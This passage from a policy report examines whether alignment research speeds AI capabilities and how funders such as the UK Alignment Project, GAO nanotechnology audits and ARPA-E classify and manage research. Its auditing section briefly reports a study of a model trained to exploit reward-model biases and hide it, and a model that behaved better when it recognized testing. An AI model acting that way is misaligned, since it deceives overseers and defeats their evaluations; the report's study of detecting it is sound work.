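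On the opposing side, other researchers had been training agents from human ratings and comparisons since at least 2009, and the 2017 method built on their work. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that recommendation, advertising, search and translation systems also use human feedback. In 2021, researchers at Google trained a language model, FLAN, to follow instructions using existing datasets rewritten as requests, without any preference comparisons. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tests in which neither model saw worked examples.

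Given this history, companies would very likely have built assistants that follow instructions even without alignment researchers, because the commercial reward was large and more than one technique worked. It is less clear when they would have done so. If alignment researchers brought popular chatbots forward by even a year, they also brought forward the investment that followed, and the extra year of growth may have had lasting effects. If they saved only a few months, the effect was probably minor. No study has estimated how much later chatbots would have arrived without them, and the few alternatives with known dates, such as FLAN, don't show when a company would have turned one into a product as good as ChatGPT.

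RLHF has also helped alignment. Developers use it to train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many later alignment methods build on it. But nobody has measured how much it added to alignment either, so we cannot tell from the history whether RLHF improved the ratio of alignment to capabilities.

### What engineers have taken from interpretability

The clearest case in interpretability involves induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2021 and 2022. These are small mechanisms in transformers, the design behind most language models, that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Curie" after the next "Marie".

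Transformers use attention, which compares every word with every other word, so the computation required grows with the square of the text's length. Academic researchers looking for a design that needed less computation tested whether rival models could do what induction heads do. The rivals did poorly, so the team built a new model, H3, to fix the weakness. Some of the same people then built Hyena (2023), which matched a transformer of similar size with 20% less training computation and ran 100 times faster than attention on very long texts. Guest and colleagues quote its designers as saying that the work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability.

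That is unusually good testimony about cause, but it comes from the people who did the work, and they had other sources too. A closely related memory test had been in use since at least 2014. Hyena did not replace attention. Later designs for long texts, including Mamba, also used induction tests, and some current models combine components of this kind with attention. The finding seems to have helped an existing line of research choose better targets.

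Other contributions came from people who study the inside of models for reasons other than alignment. In 2023 researchers at MIT, Meta and elsewhere found that language models direct a lot of attention to the first few words of a text, whatever those words are. A system that discards them to save memory starts producing nonsense. Keeping the first four let models run on texts of up to four million words or word fragments. The finding made models cheaper to run, but an alignment funder could not have prevented it by funding something else.

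Model editing is a weaker example of interpretability work advancing capabilities than it first appears. In "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where a model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They scrambled the model's representation of "Space Needle" so that it no longer answered "Seattle", then restored one internal state at a time to see which one brought the answer back. Middle layers mattered most, and editing a single weight matrix there could make a model treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome.

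"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (2022) searched for where a language model stores a fact by corrupting the model's input and testing which internal states, when restored, brought back the correct answer. It then used the results to choose which layer to edit to change the fact. The editing worked, but a year later Peter Hase and colleagues showed that its success had little to do with the search. The layers where restoring a state helped most were not the best layers to edit. An interpretability finding can therefore inspire a useful technique without explaining why it works, and a citation from the technique to the finding would overstate how much the finding contributed.

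Interpretability research can improve products more directly when its methods are used in training. The experiments on preference data and hallucination at the start of this report did this by turning features and probes into training signals. In 2025 Anthropic researchers found directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery or a tendency to invent facts. Pushing the model along such a direction during training made it less likely to acquire the trait, with little loss of general ability. The researchers also used the directions to identify training examples that would instill unwanted traits. As with the preference data, a company could use these methods for commercial reasons.

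### What auditors have taken from it

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the known biases of its reward system and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The successful teams used several methods, so their success can't be attributed to interpretability alone.

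Anthropic also used interpretability tools to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. The model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal representations linked to that recognition, it misbehaved somewhat more often. This showed that ordinary tests had made the model look slightly better behaved than it was, which researchers could not have learned from its answers alone.

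In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features, did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests, and the team shifted effort away from them. Tools that barely work for auditors are also unlikely to transform training, so results like this lower both the expected safety benefit and the expected contribution to capabilities.

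The published record probably understates both uses. Companies rarely explain which findings shaped their architectures, and they have little reason to publish a training trick that gives them an advantage, though they have more reason to publicize an audit.

### What citation studies cover

Citations could show how often capabilities researchers draw on safety papers, but no study of citations between the two fields seems to exist. One of the closest studies, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, counted about 30,000 safety-related articles from 2017 to 2022, around 2% of all AI research. These articles averaged 33 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. Citations from capabilities researchers may explain some of the difference, but so may safety researchers citing each other.

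*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped links between authors in AI safety and AI ethics and found the two communities fairly separate. Researchers could map links between safety and capabilities authors in the same way. The model-editing case suggests reading the citing papers as well as counting them.

### Four positions on capability side effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety researchers should avoid advancing capabilities as a side effect where they can. They reason that plenty of people already work on making models more capable, so a safety researcher adds most by doing work that would not happen otherwise. When colleagues say they need stronger models to study future dangers, the two reply that other researchers will build those models anyway and that many useful problems do not depend on them. They single out human feedback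 on everyday tasks as a method that predictably advances capabilities, because people prefer smarter models.

Researchers can test whether they are following this advice. Its weakness is that small, measurable effects are easier to avoid than rare, large ones. A paper on induction heads would have passed any test of whether it improved a model, because it didn't change any model.

Other alignment researchers welcome commercial benefits. They argue that companies reliably adopt safety methods only when the methods also improve products, as RLHF did, and won't use a method that makes a model worse. This is persuasive about adoption but a poor argument for public funding, which may displace money companies would have spent anyway. The exception is early research with a distant or uncertain payoff. The 2017 paper was arguably such research, which is also why its effects were hard to foresee.

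More suspicious critics think that interpretability mainly serves AI companies. They argue that tools for looking inside a model help engineers find waste and fix weaknesses, and that commercial demand has drawn idealistic researchers into this work. The documented cases give them some support, especially where features are used as training signals. But few documented findings have changed a major architecture, and some of the clearest efficiency gains came from people with no connection to alignment. Companies may be using interpretability privately in ways that would prove the critics right, but nobody outside can check.

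Safety and capabilities clearly overlap, but developers can evidently make choices that affect one more than the other. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar scores for general knowledge differed considerably in safety, and that the differences lined up with which company had made them. Some people deny that the two can be separated. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in "Planning for AGI and Beyond" (2023) that treating them separately is a false dichotomy and that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models.

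### Leakage by type of research

Evaluation and formal verification also advance capabilities, in other ways. GPQA contains difficult science questions designed partly for experiments on how people could supervise AI that knows more than they do. It has since become a standard test of capability, and Wang and colleagues used it as one. A popular benchmark shows developers where their models fall short and gives them a target.

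Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a specification. Software that checks proofs can also check a model's own proofs instantly, which makes the result a good reward for training. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system this way, using Lean, a proof checker that came from outside alignment research. In 2024, AlphaProof helped the company reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

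The strengths below are relative and describe how much the results of typical projects are likely to advance capabilities. They do not account for what companies would have discovered themselves.

| Type of research | Likely route into capabilities | Likely strength | What rests on evidence | What rests on judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Ideas for training or supervising stronger systems | Weak and slow | Little in AI; in medicine, basic research reached patents almost as often as applied work | The rating itself |
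| Evaluation | Benchmarks reveal weaknesses and become targets | Weak to moderate | GPQA's use as a capability test | How much faster models improved as a result |
| Analysis-only interpretability | Hints for cheaper or better architectures | Usually weak, occasionally moderate | H3 and Hyena drew on work about induction heads | How often this happens inside companies |
| Interpretability used in training | Cheaper training signals and better selection of data | Moderate to strong | Experiments that reduced hallucination or changed a model's traits | How widely companies use the methods in products |
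| Preference training | More useful products, which attract users and investment | Strong | InstructGPT's results and the method's use in ChatGPT | How much sooner alignment researchers made it happen |
| Formal verification | Automatic checking of answers, used as a reward | Moderate for general tools, weak for proofs about one system | AlphaProof's training with Lean | How much new alignment funding would add to existing tools |

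## How programmes decide what counts as safety research

To favour some kinds of AI research over others, a funder has to decide which kind each application is. Officials misclassify applications even when nobody is trying to mislead them. The closest audited precedent comes from nanotechnology, the engineering of materials a few billionths of a metre across. In the 2000s, the US government spent heavily on making nanotechnology more useful and a little on finding out whether it was dangerous. Auditors checked twice whether agencies had correctly distinguished the two kinds of research.

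### Two audits of nanotechnology risk research

The National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinated the research of 25 federal agencies but had no money of its own. For fiscal year 2006, it reported that agencies had spent $37.7 million, about 3% of their $1.3 billion nanotechnology research budget, on projects whose primary purpose was to understand and address risks to health and the environment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, checked the figure in *Nanotechnology* (2008).

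The auditors examined 119 projects from the five agencies that accounted for 96% of the money. Team members independently read abstracts and grant applications to judge each project's main purpose. They then discussed doubtful cases with the agencies and changed their judgements when an agency had good evidence.

Twenty-two projects, worth about $6.5 million or 18% of the money, were judged to have some other main purpose. Many of these used nanotechnology to solve an environmental problem instead of studying whether nanotechnology caused one. Some developed better filters for water or gas, and others cleaned up polluted soil.

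The National Science Foundation (NSF) ran 20 of the 22 projects the auditors rejected, and those 20 accounted for 30% of the money it had reported as risk research. The auditors rejected nothing from the Environmental Protection Agency or the NIH. An agency with a narrow protective mission can label its research correctly almost by default, but the NSF funds research in almost every field and had to decide case by case.

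GAO traced the errors to two gaps in the reporting rules:

1. **No category for the work.** Until 2004, the initiative sorted research into nine "grand challenges", one of which covered environmental improvement. The categories that replaced them had no place for such projects. Agencies had already started funding many of the 22, and programme managers moved them to risk research because no other category was closer.
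2. **No rule for splitting a budget.** Agencies could not report the same dollar twice, but nobody told them whether or how to divide a project between topics. This mattered most for large centres that studied risk alongside other things. The NSF divided their budgets between categories, while the other four agencies did not split projects at all.

The White House budget office reviewed only the agencies' totals, so it had little chance of noticing a misfiled project.

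The audit's 18% is better evidence of how often well-meaning officials misclassify research when the rules are vague than of how often applicants relabel their work. Researchers had started many of these projects openly as environmental engineering, and the agencies changed the label later. In an alignment programme, funding depends partly on the label, so applicants have a motive to relabel their work that these researchers lacked.

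The official total also left out relevant work. Between 2004 and 2007, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran 15 projects on the risks of nanomaterials, including one on whether particles in sunscreen pass through the skin. None counted, because the FDA had no research budget. NIH research on delivering drugs with nanoparticles produced useful toxicity data, but the primary-purpose test excluded it because its main aim was medical.

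GAO's second review, *Nanotechnology* (2012), found that 43 of the 236 projects that seven agencies had reported as risk research for 2010, again 18%, were not clearly directed at risk. Those 43 projects had received $15.5 million. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the 2012 figure includes projects whose purpose was merely unclear, but there was little sign of improvement. The government had still not issued the guidance that GAO recommended in 2008. NSF officials said they had counted projects with some relevance to risk, although the official definition required risk to be the main subject.

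The auditors could not tell whether several projects on nanoparticle drugs were about safety or effectiveness. The health department pointed out that the law requires regulators to evaluate the two in relation to each other. Research that makes a language model hallucinate less is hard to classify for much the same reason.

Agencies also followed different rules. NIH policy did not allow officials to split a project between categories. The FDA counted all its nanotechnology research as risk research, reasoning that risk research was its mission. The NIH searched for projects by keyword and missed one relevant project because its description didn't contain the keywords.

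Reported spending on risk research rose from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010, but it is hard to know how much the research itself grew because the totals were not counted consistently. For example, the 2010 total included $7.3 million from the FDA, which was left out of the 2006 total.

### How much the definition changes the total

Andrew Maynard, chief science adviser to a think-tank project on emerging nanotechnologies, thought that the official figures were much too generous. Maynard (2008), in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, graded projects on a four-level scale:

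- **High:** the research is specifically and explicitly about risk.
- **Substantial:** it is mainly about applications or basic science but has substantial, explicit relevance to risk.
- **Some:** it is about applications or basic science but may also produce useful data on hazards.
- **Marginal:** it informs the study of risk only slightly, for example by improving a general-purpose microscope.

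Maynard applied the scale to 246 projects in the government's risk research strategy, a broader list than the one GAO had audited. The strategy put spending on risk research at $68 million. He rated only 62 of the projects highly relevant and estimated their funding at about $13 million.

| Who counted | What they counted for 2006 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Government research strategy | Research it described as focused on risk | $68 million |
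| Government budget report | Projects mainly about risk, according to the agencies | $37.7 million |
| GAO | Projects mainly about risk, according to the auditors (five agencies) | $30.5 million |
| Maynard | High or substantial relevance, from the strategy's list | $28.9 million |
| Maynard | High relevance, from his own longer list | $20.4 million |
| Maynard | High relevance, from the strategy's list | $12.8 million |

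The largest total is more than five times the smallest, although all describe the same government in the same year. Some of the gap comes from differences between the lists. Maynard's lowest figure may also be too low, because more than a dozen of his highly relevant projects have no funding estimate, though some may have received nothing that year. A low total suited his campaign for at least $50 million a year of targeted risk research.

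His scale is still more useful than a single yes or no, because anyone who finds it too strict can include the next level. It also shows why large facilities need special treatment. He gave a marginal rating to a national magnet laboratory on the strategy's list, whose estimated annual funding of $28.6 million was more than twice his total for all the highly relevant projects. Counting all of that laboratory's funding, a small share or none could change the total more than dozens of decisions about ordinary grants.

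### What the UK Alignment Project funds

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, which makes grants of £50,000 to £1 million. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, a project is in scope if it aims to address either of two questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try to.

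Both of AISI's questions concern systems that might do serious harm on their own, the danger that Jha and colleagues call takeover. The UK government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, describes alignment more broadly and includes reliable performance in high-stakes environments. A company that makes a medical chatbot more accurate could easily claim to be working on reliable performance, but would struggle to connect its project to either question.

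The rest of the call is more open. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* encourages researchers who are unsure whether their idea fits to apply and let AISI decide. Research Connect's funding listing, *AISI Alignment Project*, includes interpretability and "post-training and elicitation" among the priority areas. Post-training covers methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Both are useful for alignment but also close to what companies do to improve products.

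Reviewers judge proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team, and a proposal must pass on all five. No criterion covers whether the results could advance capabilities, so a reviewer who is worried about this has no obvious place to record it. Under practical use, applicants are also asked to consider the needs of industry or regulators, which could favour work that companies want.

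The Alignment Project's criteria also don't include whether the research would happen without the grant. AISI's smaller Challenge Fund does seek research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to UK AISI's *Grants*. The Alignment Project requires applicants to declare money from other sources, which gives reviewers some information about whether a grant would displace other funding. But a declaration of existing grants would not reveal that a laboratory had planned to pay for the work itself.

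UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists ineligible costs but no ineligible research topics. Grants cannot pay for lobbying, equipment meant mainly for use after the project, or staff training. Applicants may study new threats as well as defences if they can show the work is relevant to AI safety.

The rule on training costs is in tension with AISI's aim of attracting people from other fields. AISI expects teams to start with the necessary skills, and recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months, or only 4 to 6 months if it funds them directly. A complexity theorist who needs a year to retrain would have little time left. AISI pairs shortlisted applicants with one of its own researchers, which should help, but the terms still suit people who already work on topics close to alignment.

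UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so fewer than one in 13 applications succeeded. The published awards include work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science, which suggests the call reached well beyond machine learning, but they do not show how many winners changed research direction to take part.

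One award shows how hard it is to separate safety research from capabilities research. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Existing optimizers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford optimizer follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to steer training toward aligned solutions. The project will also test whether a change to the model's attention mechanism speeds up training and improves performance.

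The purpose of developing a faster optimizer is plausibly alignment, and a method has to work on realistic models before anyone can use it for safety. But the optimizer would also help every company that trains models. AISI's criteria let reviewers reward the safety benefit but don't require them to weigh the boost to capabilities.

Official accounts of the funding differ. The announcement of the awards gives £27 million as the total available for alignment research, including new contributions. The programme's home page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, says more than £27 million was awarded in the first round. AISI had expected to open a second round in summer 2026. By August, the home page said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

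The government also promotes alignment as a way to speed up AI adoption, reasoning that people will use systems more if they can trust them. This is a reasonable economic aim, but it makes a strict definition of safety research harder to defend. If wider use is a goal, a project that makes a commercial system more attractive counts as a success, even if the extra revenue pays for a more powerful successor. A funder that wants both safety and adoption needs to decide in advance which takes priority when they conflict.

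### Company money in a public programme

Several of the Alignment Project's partners, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, build advanced AI or sell the computing power to run it. OpenAI is contributing £5.6 million, about a fifth of the project's £27 million.

Company money pays for research by outsiders, and Amazon's computing resources allow experiments that few universities could afford. But if OpenAI took the £5.6 million from its own alignment budget, total spending on alignment would not rise. Independent researchers would do more of the work and OpenAI's staff would do less. That might still be an improvement, since independent researchers are freer to publish unwelcome results.

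Companies could also influence which projects win funding. OpenAI said its contribution would not affect selection, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The panel that assesses full applications is separate from the AISI researchers who help applicants prepare them. However, AISI's guidance allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. A company that did this would probably prefer research it could use, even if it did not intend to steer the programme toward capabilities.

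The Alignment Project's intellectual property terms could also, in principle, give partner companies access to results before publication. Recipients own what they produce, but the programme gets a free worldwide licence to use it and can pass that licence on to others. The programme could reduce this concern by publishing who may receive such a licence and when.

For-profit applicants may receive venture capital instead of a grant. Private investors then bear the cost, which reduces the risk that public money pays for work they would have funded anyway. But investors need a return, so this part of the programme is likely to favour alignment work that companies can sell.

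Companies also know whether they are already working on a proposed idea, which public reviewers need to find out. AISI could ask its industry partners to say in confidence which shortlisted projects overlap with their own research. The partners might exaggerate or refuse, but even a partial answer would help more than an outside guess.

### How other governments draw the line

The clearest attempt to exclude capabilities research is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme the US National Science Foundation opened in 2023 with some funding from Open Philanthropy. Its call for proposals ruled out work that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better ordinary performance, such as higher accuracy on standard tasks.

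Under this rule, funders judge a project by both its topic and how it is supposed to improve safety. The rule would exclude a plan to make a medical model safer by making it more accurate, but allow a plan to make the model recognize unfamiliar cases and call a doctor. It does not exclude safety research with commercial uses, so it does little to limit spillover. It also depends on applicants honestly describing how their projects would improve safety.

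America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, recommends that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness to attack, together with the NSF and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The stated reason is that unpredictable behaviour makes it hard to use advanced AI in defence and other areas where lives are at stake.

Most of these topics would appear in any alignment programme, but the purpose here is to use AI more widely. The plan only made recommendations and provided no money. White House research priorities issued that September again included interpretability and control. A list of topics leaves room for almost any work on dependable military AI, so how well a resulting programme targets alignment will depend on the wording of its calls for proposals.

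Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute, which funds outside research mainly through the research organization CIFAR. The projects cover technical alignment, fake evidence in courts, and bias against dialects. Jha and colleagues would call much of this work social judiciousness. It is legitimate safety research under a broad definition, but adding it to the UK's total would overstate funding for work on preventing AI takeover.

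The National Natural Science Foundation of China has gone furthest in combining safety and capabilities research. Its major research plan, which began in 2021, seeks AI methods that are both explainable and generalizable. A method that generalizes works well on problems unlike those it was trained on. This can make a system safer and certainly makes it more capable. The plan's title names both aims, so the foundation is not relabelling capabilities work as safety research. But an analyst who counted the whole plan as interpretability funding would repeat the NSF's mistake of accepting anything with some relevance to safety.

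Ranking these programmes by how much safety research they fund would require applying one definition to all their grants. Maynard's scale would be a good starting point, with alignment in place of nanotechnology risk.

### Five proposals under three definitions

A hypothetical set of proposals shows how much the choice of definition matters. Suppose that each of the following teams asks for £1 million:

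- **Flaw finder:** an interpretability team will build a tool that finds hidden flaws in a model.
- **Truthfulness reward:** a company will use probes as a training signal so that its model makes fewer false statements.
- **Skipped computation:** a laboratory will use interpretability to find calculations that a model can leave out.
- **Tamper-proof logs:** a cryptographer will design records of an AI agent's actions that the agent cannot alter.
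- **Predictable optimizer:** mathematicians will develop a training method with more predictable results, hoping to steer models away from harmful aims. It may also make training faster.

Some programmes define safety research by topic and count any project on alignment or interpretability, while others use a primary-purpose test and count a project only if alignment is its main aim. Reviewers can judge the main aim from what the team would count as success and how it would spend most of the money.

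A marginal-effect test estimates how much a grant would advance capabilities beyond what would have happened without it. It can use the earlier formula, e = p × s × (1 − q), where p is the chance of use, s is the size of the improvement and q is the chance that companies would have found it anyway. Suppose the funder rejects any project with e above 0.1%. The inputs below are hypothetical.

| Proposal | Topic definition | Primary-purpose test | p | s | q | e | Marginal-effect test |
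|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw finder | Accept | Accept | 0.3 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.075% | Accept |
| Truthfulness reward | Accept | Disputed | 0.9 | 1% | 0.9 | 0.09% | Accept, narrowly |
| Skipped computation | Accept | Reject | 0.9 | 2% | 0.8 | 0.36% | Reject |
| Tamper-proof logs | Reject | Accept | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.005% | Accept |
| Predictable optimizer | Accept | Accept | 0.3 | 5% | 0.3 | 1.05% | Reject |

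Only the flaw finder clearly qualifies under every definition. The topic definition leads to the worst mistakes, since it includes a project to make models cheaper and excludes the cryptographer, whose work would help people supervise AI. An applicant can also satisfy it by using the right words.

The primary-purpose test corrects both errors. It is hard to apply to the truthfulness reward, because the result depends on whether the reviewer considers false statements an alignment problem or a product defect. The optimizer also passes because its intended purpose is safety, even though the work could still advance capabilities.

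The marginal-effect test rejects the optimizer proposal, perhaps wrongly, because new optimizers rarely replace the standard ones. If the chance of use is 2% instead of 30%, e falls to 0.07% and the proposal passes. For the truthfulness reward, lowering q from 0.9 to 0.5 raises e to 0.45%, and the proposal fails. Two sensible reviewers could easily disagree by that much, and nobody has the data to settle it.

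The cap also ignores benefits to alignment. If the optimizer raised alignment by 3%, it would improve the ratio of alignment to capabilities but still fail the test. The truthfulness reward passes mainly because companies would develop it anyway, which is also a good reason not to spend public money on it. A funder that adopts this test needs to ask separately what the grant adds to alignment.

The definitions also differ in how much reviewer time they require. Suppose a topic check takes one reader 10 minutes, a purpose test takes two readers 45 minutes each, and a marginal-effect test takes three specialists four hours each. Reviewing 800 applications would then take about 130, 1,200 and 9,600 hours, respectively. Specialists who can estimate a project's effect on capabilities are scarce, and many work for AI companies or hope to receive grants themselves.

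Using the tests in stages would be much cheaper. The funder could check the topic of all 800 applications, test the purpose of the 101 on the shortlist, and estimate marginal effects for the 20 hardest cases. That would take about 525 hours and, at £100 an hour, cost roughly £52,500, or 0.2% of a £27 million programme. The topic check should remove only applications with no plausible connection to alignment, so that the cryptographer's application reaches the next stage.

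### Writing a better definition

The nanotechnology audits suggest that capability work with safety applications should have its own category. Without one, officials have to choose between rejecting a worthwhile project and calling it alignment. The truthfulness reward could go there, and so could the optimizer if reviewers think its main value is faster training. The funder can still pay for such work, but should report it separately and leave it out of the alignment total.

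Programmes also need a category for projects that use AI to make something else safer. A system that detects gas leaks or software flaws may be valuable, but it does not make AI behave as intended. These projects are the closest equivalent to the nanotechnology projects that cleaned up pollution, and a call with "safety" in its title will attract them.

Funders need a rule for counting projects that mix alignment and capabilities work. Suppose a £1 million project spends £500,000 on finding hidden flaws in models, £200,000 on making models faster and £300,000 on computing that both parts share. Splitting the shared cost 5:2, in line with the direct spending, gives about £714,000 for alignment and £286,000 for capabilities. Counting the whole grant as alignment would overstate alignment spending by about £286,000.

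Splitting a project into alignment and capabilities shares works less well when one experiment serves both purposes, because any split is then arbitrary. A simple convention, such as rounding to the nearest quarter, would at least prevent arguments over false precision. Reviewers should set the share instead of accepting the applicant's figure, particularly if a larger alignment share improves the chance of winning funding.

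People outside the funding agency should then re-code a sample of grants, working separately and without seeing the original labels. The agency should be able to reply before publication, as it could in GAO's audits. If the coders often disagree with each other, the problem is probably the definition. If they agree with each other but not with the agency, the agency is applying the definition badly.

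A programme the size of the Alignment Project could re-code all 60 awards, which would take 90 hours in total if two readers each spent 45 minutes per award. A larger programme could re-code a random sample, though a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If coders reject 18 of 100 sampled grants, the true share could be from about 10% to 26%. The sample should also include grants from other programmes, because relevant work missing from the total can't be found by checking only grants already labelled as alignment.

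Publishing the label and budget of every project would let outsiders repeat the exercise. Public data would also have made the dispute over the $68 million much easier to resolve. But a confidential audit can still find errors, so Maynard went too far in considering any assessment of research spending worthless without public data on individual projects.

### Leaving room for unexpected ideas

Strict definitions may keep out the research that a young field most needs. Reviewers tend to recognize alignment research by its resemblance to earlier work, so they may overlook a proposal from a cryptographer or economist who describes a problem in unfamiliar terms. The Air Force's open competitions also did better than its tightly specified ones. Alignment funders seem aware of this. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), for instance, is open to proposals outside its listed questions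 if they clearly advance the scientific objective behind those questions.

That wording is a good compromise because it sets a strict test for purpose while allowing flexibility in method. It does not help with research whose purpose becomes clear only later. Early work on induction heads would have qualified as alignment research, but a mathematician's study of the same mechanism might have had no safety aim.

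Maynard proposed two budgets to deal with this problem. One would pay for targeted research on specific, urgent questions about risk. The other would support exploratory research, in which scientists choose their own topics within an overall strategy. An alignment funder could apply the primary-purpose test strictly to the first budget and less strictly to the second, then compare what each produced after a few years.

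A funder with a strict definition of alignment research can still fund work outside it. If officials like an unusual proposal that fits no category, they can support it and label it "exploratory". The label doesn't disadvantage the researcher, and it keeps the funder's total for alignment research accurate.

This stops working if the total becomes a target. Maynard also wanted Congress to reserve at least 10% of the nanotechnology research budget for work on risk. Such a quota protects safety research from neglect, but it gives every agency a reason to count loosely related work as risk research, and 10% is more than three times the 3% that agencies reported for 2006. A government that sets a similar quota for alignment should measure compliance with the independently re-coded total, not the agencies' own figures.

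## Programme evaluations and what they show about milestones

A project can drift off target even if it was labelled correctly at the time of the award. Some funders guard against this by setting milestones and having a manager who can act when a team misses them. The fullest record of how this works comes from a US energy agency. Two government programmes, one American and one British, have tried the approach on AI.

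### How a managed programme works

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, describe how programmes run at DARPA and at ARPA-E, the agency that the US Department of Energy modelled on it:

1. The agency hires a programme manager from a university, a company or elsewhere in government, usually for three to five years.
2. The manager looks for a neglected technical problem, consults researchers and pitches a programme to the agency's leaders. At ARPA-E this can take 18 months.
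3. The manager often gives the programme a numerical target. In 2010, for example, an ARPA-E programme on electricity storage considered only ideas with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour.
4. The manager chooses the teams. ARPA-E's managers treat outside reviewers' scores as advice, and DARPA's can do without them.
5. Each team agrees milestones with the manager. Some are "go/no-go" milestones, and a team that misses one may lose the rest of its funding.
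6. The team reports every quarter. The manager can then change its budget, deadlines or milestones, or recommend that the agency end the project.

Most public funders give up nearly all of this control once they make an award, with good reason. Scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute can change direction whenever they like, and they publish more high-impact papers than similar scientists whose NIH grants fix their aims in advance. Azoulay and colleagues argue that a managed programme moves this freedom from the researcher to the manager, who explores by choosing problems and teams. If so, a poor manager does more damage than a poor official at an ordinary grants office. An alignment funder competing with AI companies' salaries may struggle to hire good managers.

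A numerical target can also influence people whom the funder never pays. The figure of $100 per kilowatt-hour became the benchmark for the whole storage industry. A well-chosen target for finding hidden flaws might become a similar benchmark for AI auditing.

### What ARPA-E's records show

ARPA-E let outside researchers analyse its internal project data, which few agencies of this kind have done. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney did much of the analysis as consultants to a committee of the National Academies. Many of the results appear in *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a chapter of the committee's 2017 assessment.

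About half of the projects that ARPA-E's managers chose would not have been funded if the agency had gone strictly in order of reviewers' scores. Managers also favoured proposals on which reviewers disagreed. The committee found no sign that the projects chosen against the ranking did worse, although too few had finished for a proper statistical test.

The average award was $2.3 million. Each quarter, managers rated a project green if it was on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, and red if it had missed major ones and might not. They gave 55% green ratings, 38% yellow and 7% red. Ratings tended to persist:

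| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of projects rated red had a better rating three months later. ARPA-E did not end projects automatically, and some with several red quarters in a row recovered and ran to full term. A rule that stopped every project at its first red rating would have ended many that managers later thought were worth continuing.

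However, a rating can also improve because the milestone has become easier. When a team missed a milestone, the manager tried to find out why, and might then lower its target, postpone the milestone or drop it. When a team met one easily, the manager might make later milestones harder. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted. The share with any milestone change is probably higher, because the database did not flag changes to a target or deadline.

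ARPA-E managers gave projects more time and money more often than they took them away. The average project gained half a year and $200,000. Managers rarely used their strongest power, which was to end a project early. They did so for 25 of 440 projects, or about 6%. The National Academies describe all 440 as completed, but elsewhere in the same chapter they count only 234 completed projects by the end of 2015. If all 25 came from that smaller group, the rate was closer to 11%.

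*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) examines how these changes related to results. Poor performance influenced managers' changes more than good performance did. Projects that lost time or money were also less likely to produce short-term research results than other projects that ended up at a similar size. For example, a project cut from $3 million to $2 million would tend to produce less than other projects that finished at $2 million. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that managers can take more risk when choosing projects because they can limit the losses later.

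The pattern fits that explanation, but it would also appear if cuts damaged healthy projects. A team that loses a third of its budget may also lose its best people. Nearly all the projects ARPA-E ended had a red rating in their final quarter, which suggests managers were cutting weak projects. But the managers gave those ratings, so the ratings are not an independent check.

Seventy percent of the projects changed managers at least once, with no measurable harm to their final ratings or their chance of finishing. This should reassure a funder whose managers stay only a few years.

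### What the energy record leaves open

Nobody knows how the same teams would have done with ordinary grants. The National Academies note that testing whether changing milestones helps would require a record of why managers made each change and a control group, which is very hard to create for a government programme. The data also cover only ARPA-E's first six years. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) found clear signs of progress, but concluded that nobody could reasonably expect the agency to have fully met its goals in so short a time and on its budget.

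The studies also overlap in authors and data. Azoulay and Fuchs sat on the committee that Goldstein and Kearney advised, and the four then wrote their 2018 paper together. Their publications agree largely because they analyse the same data, so they don't count as separate confirmations.

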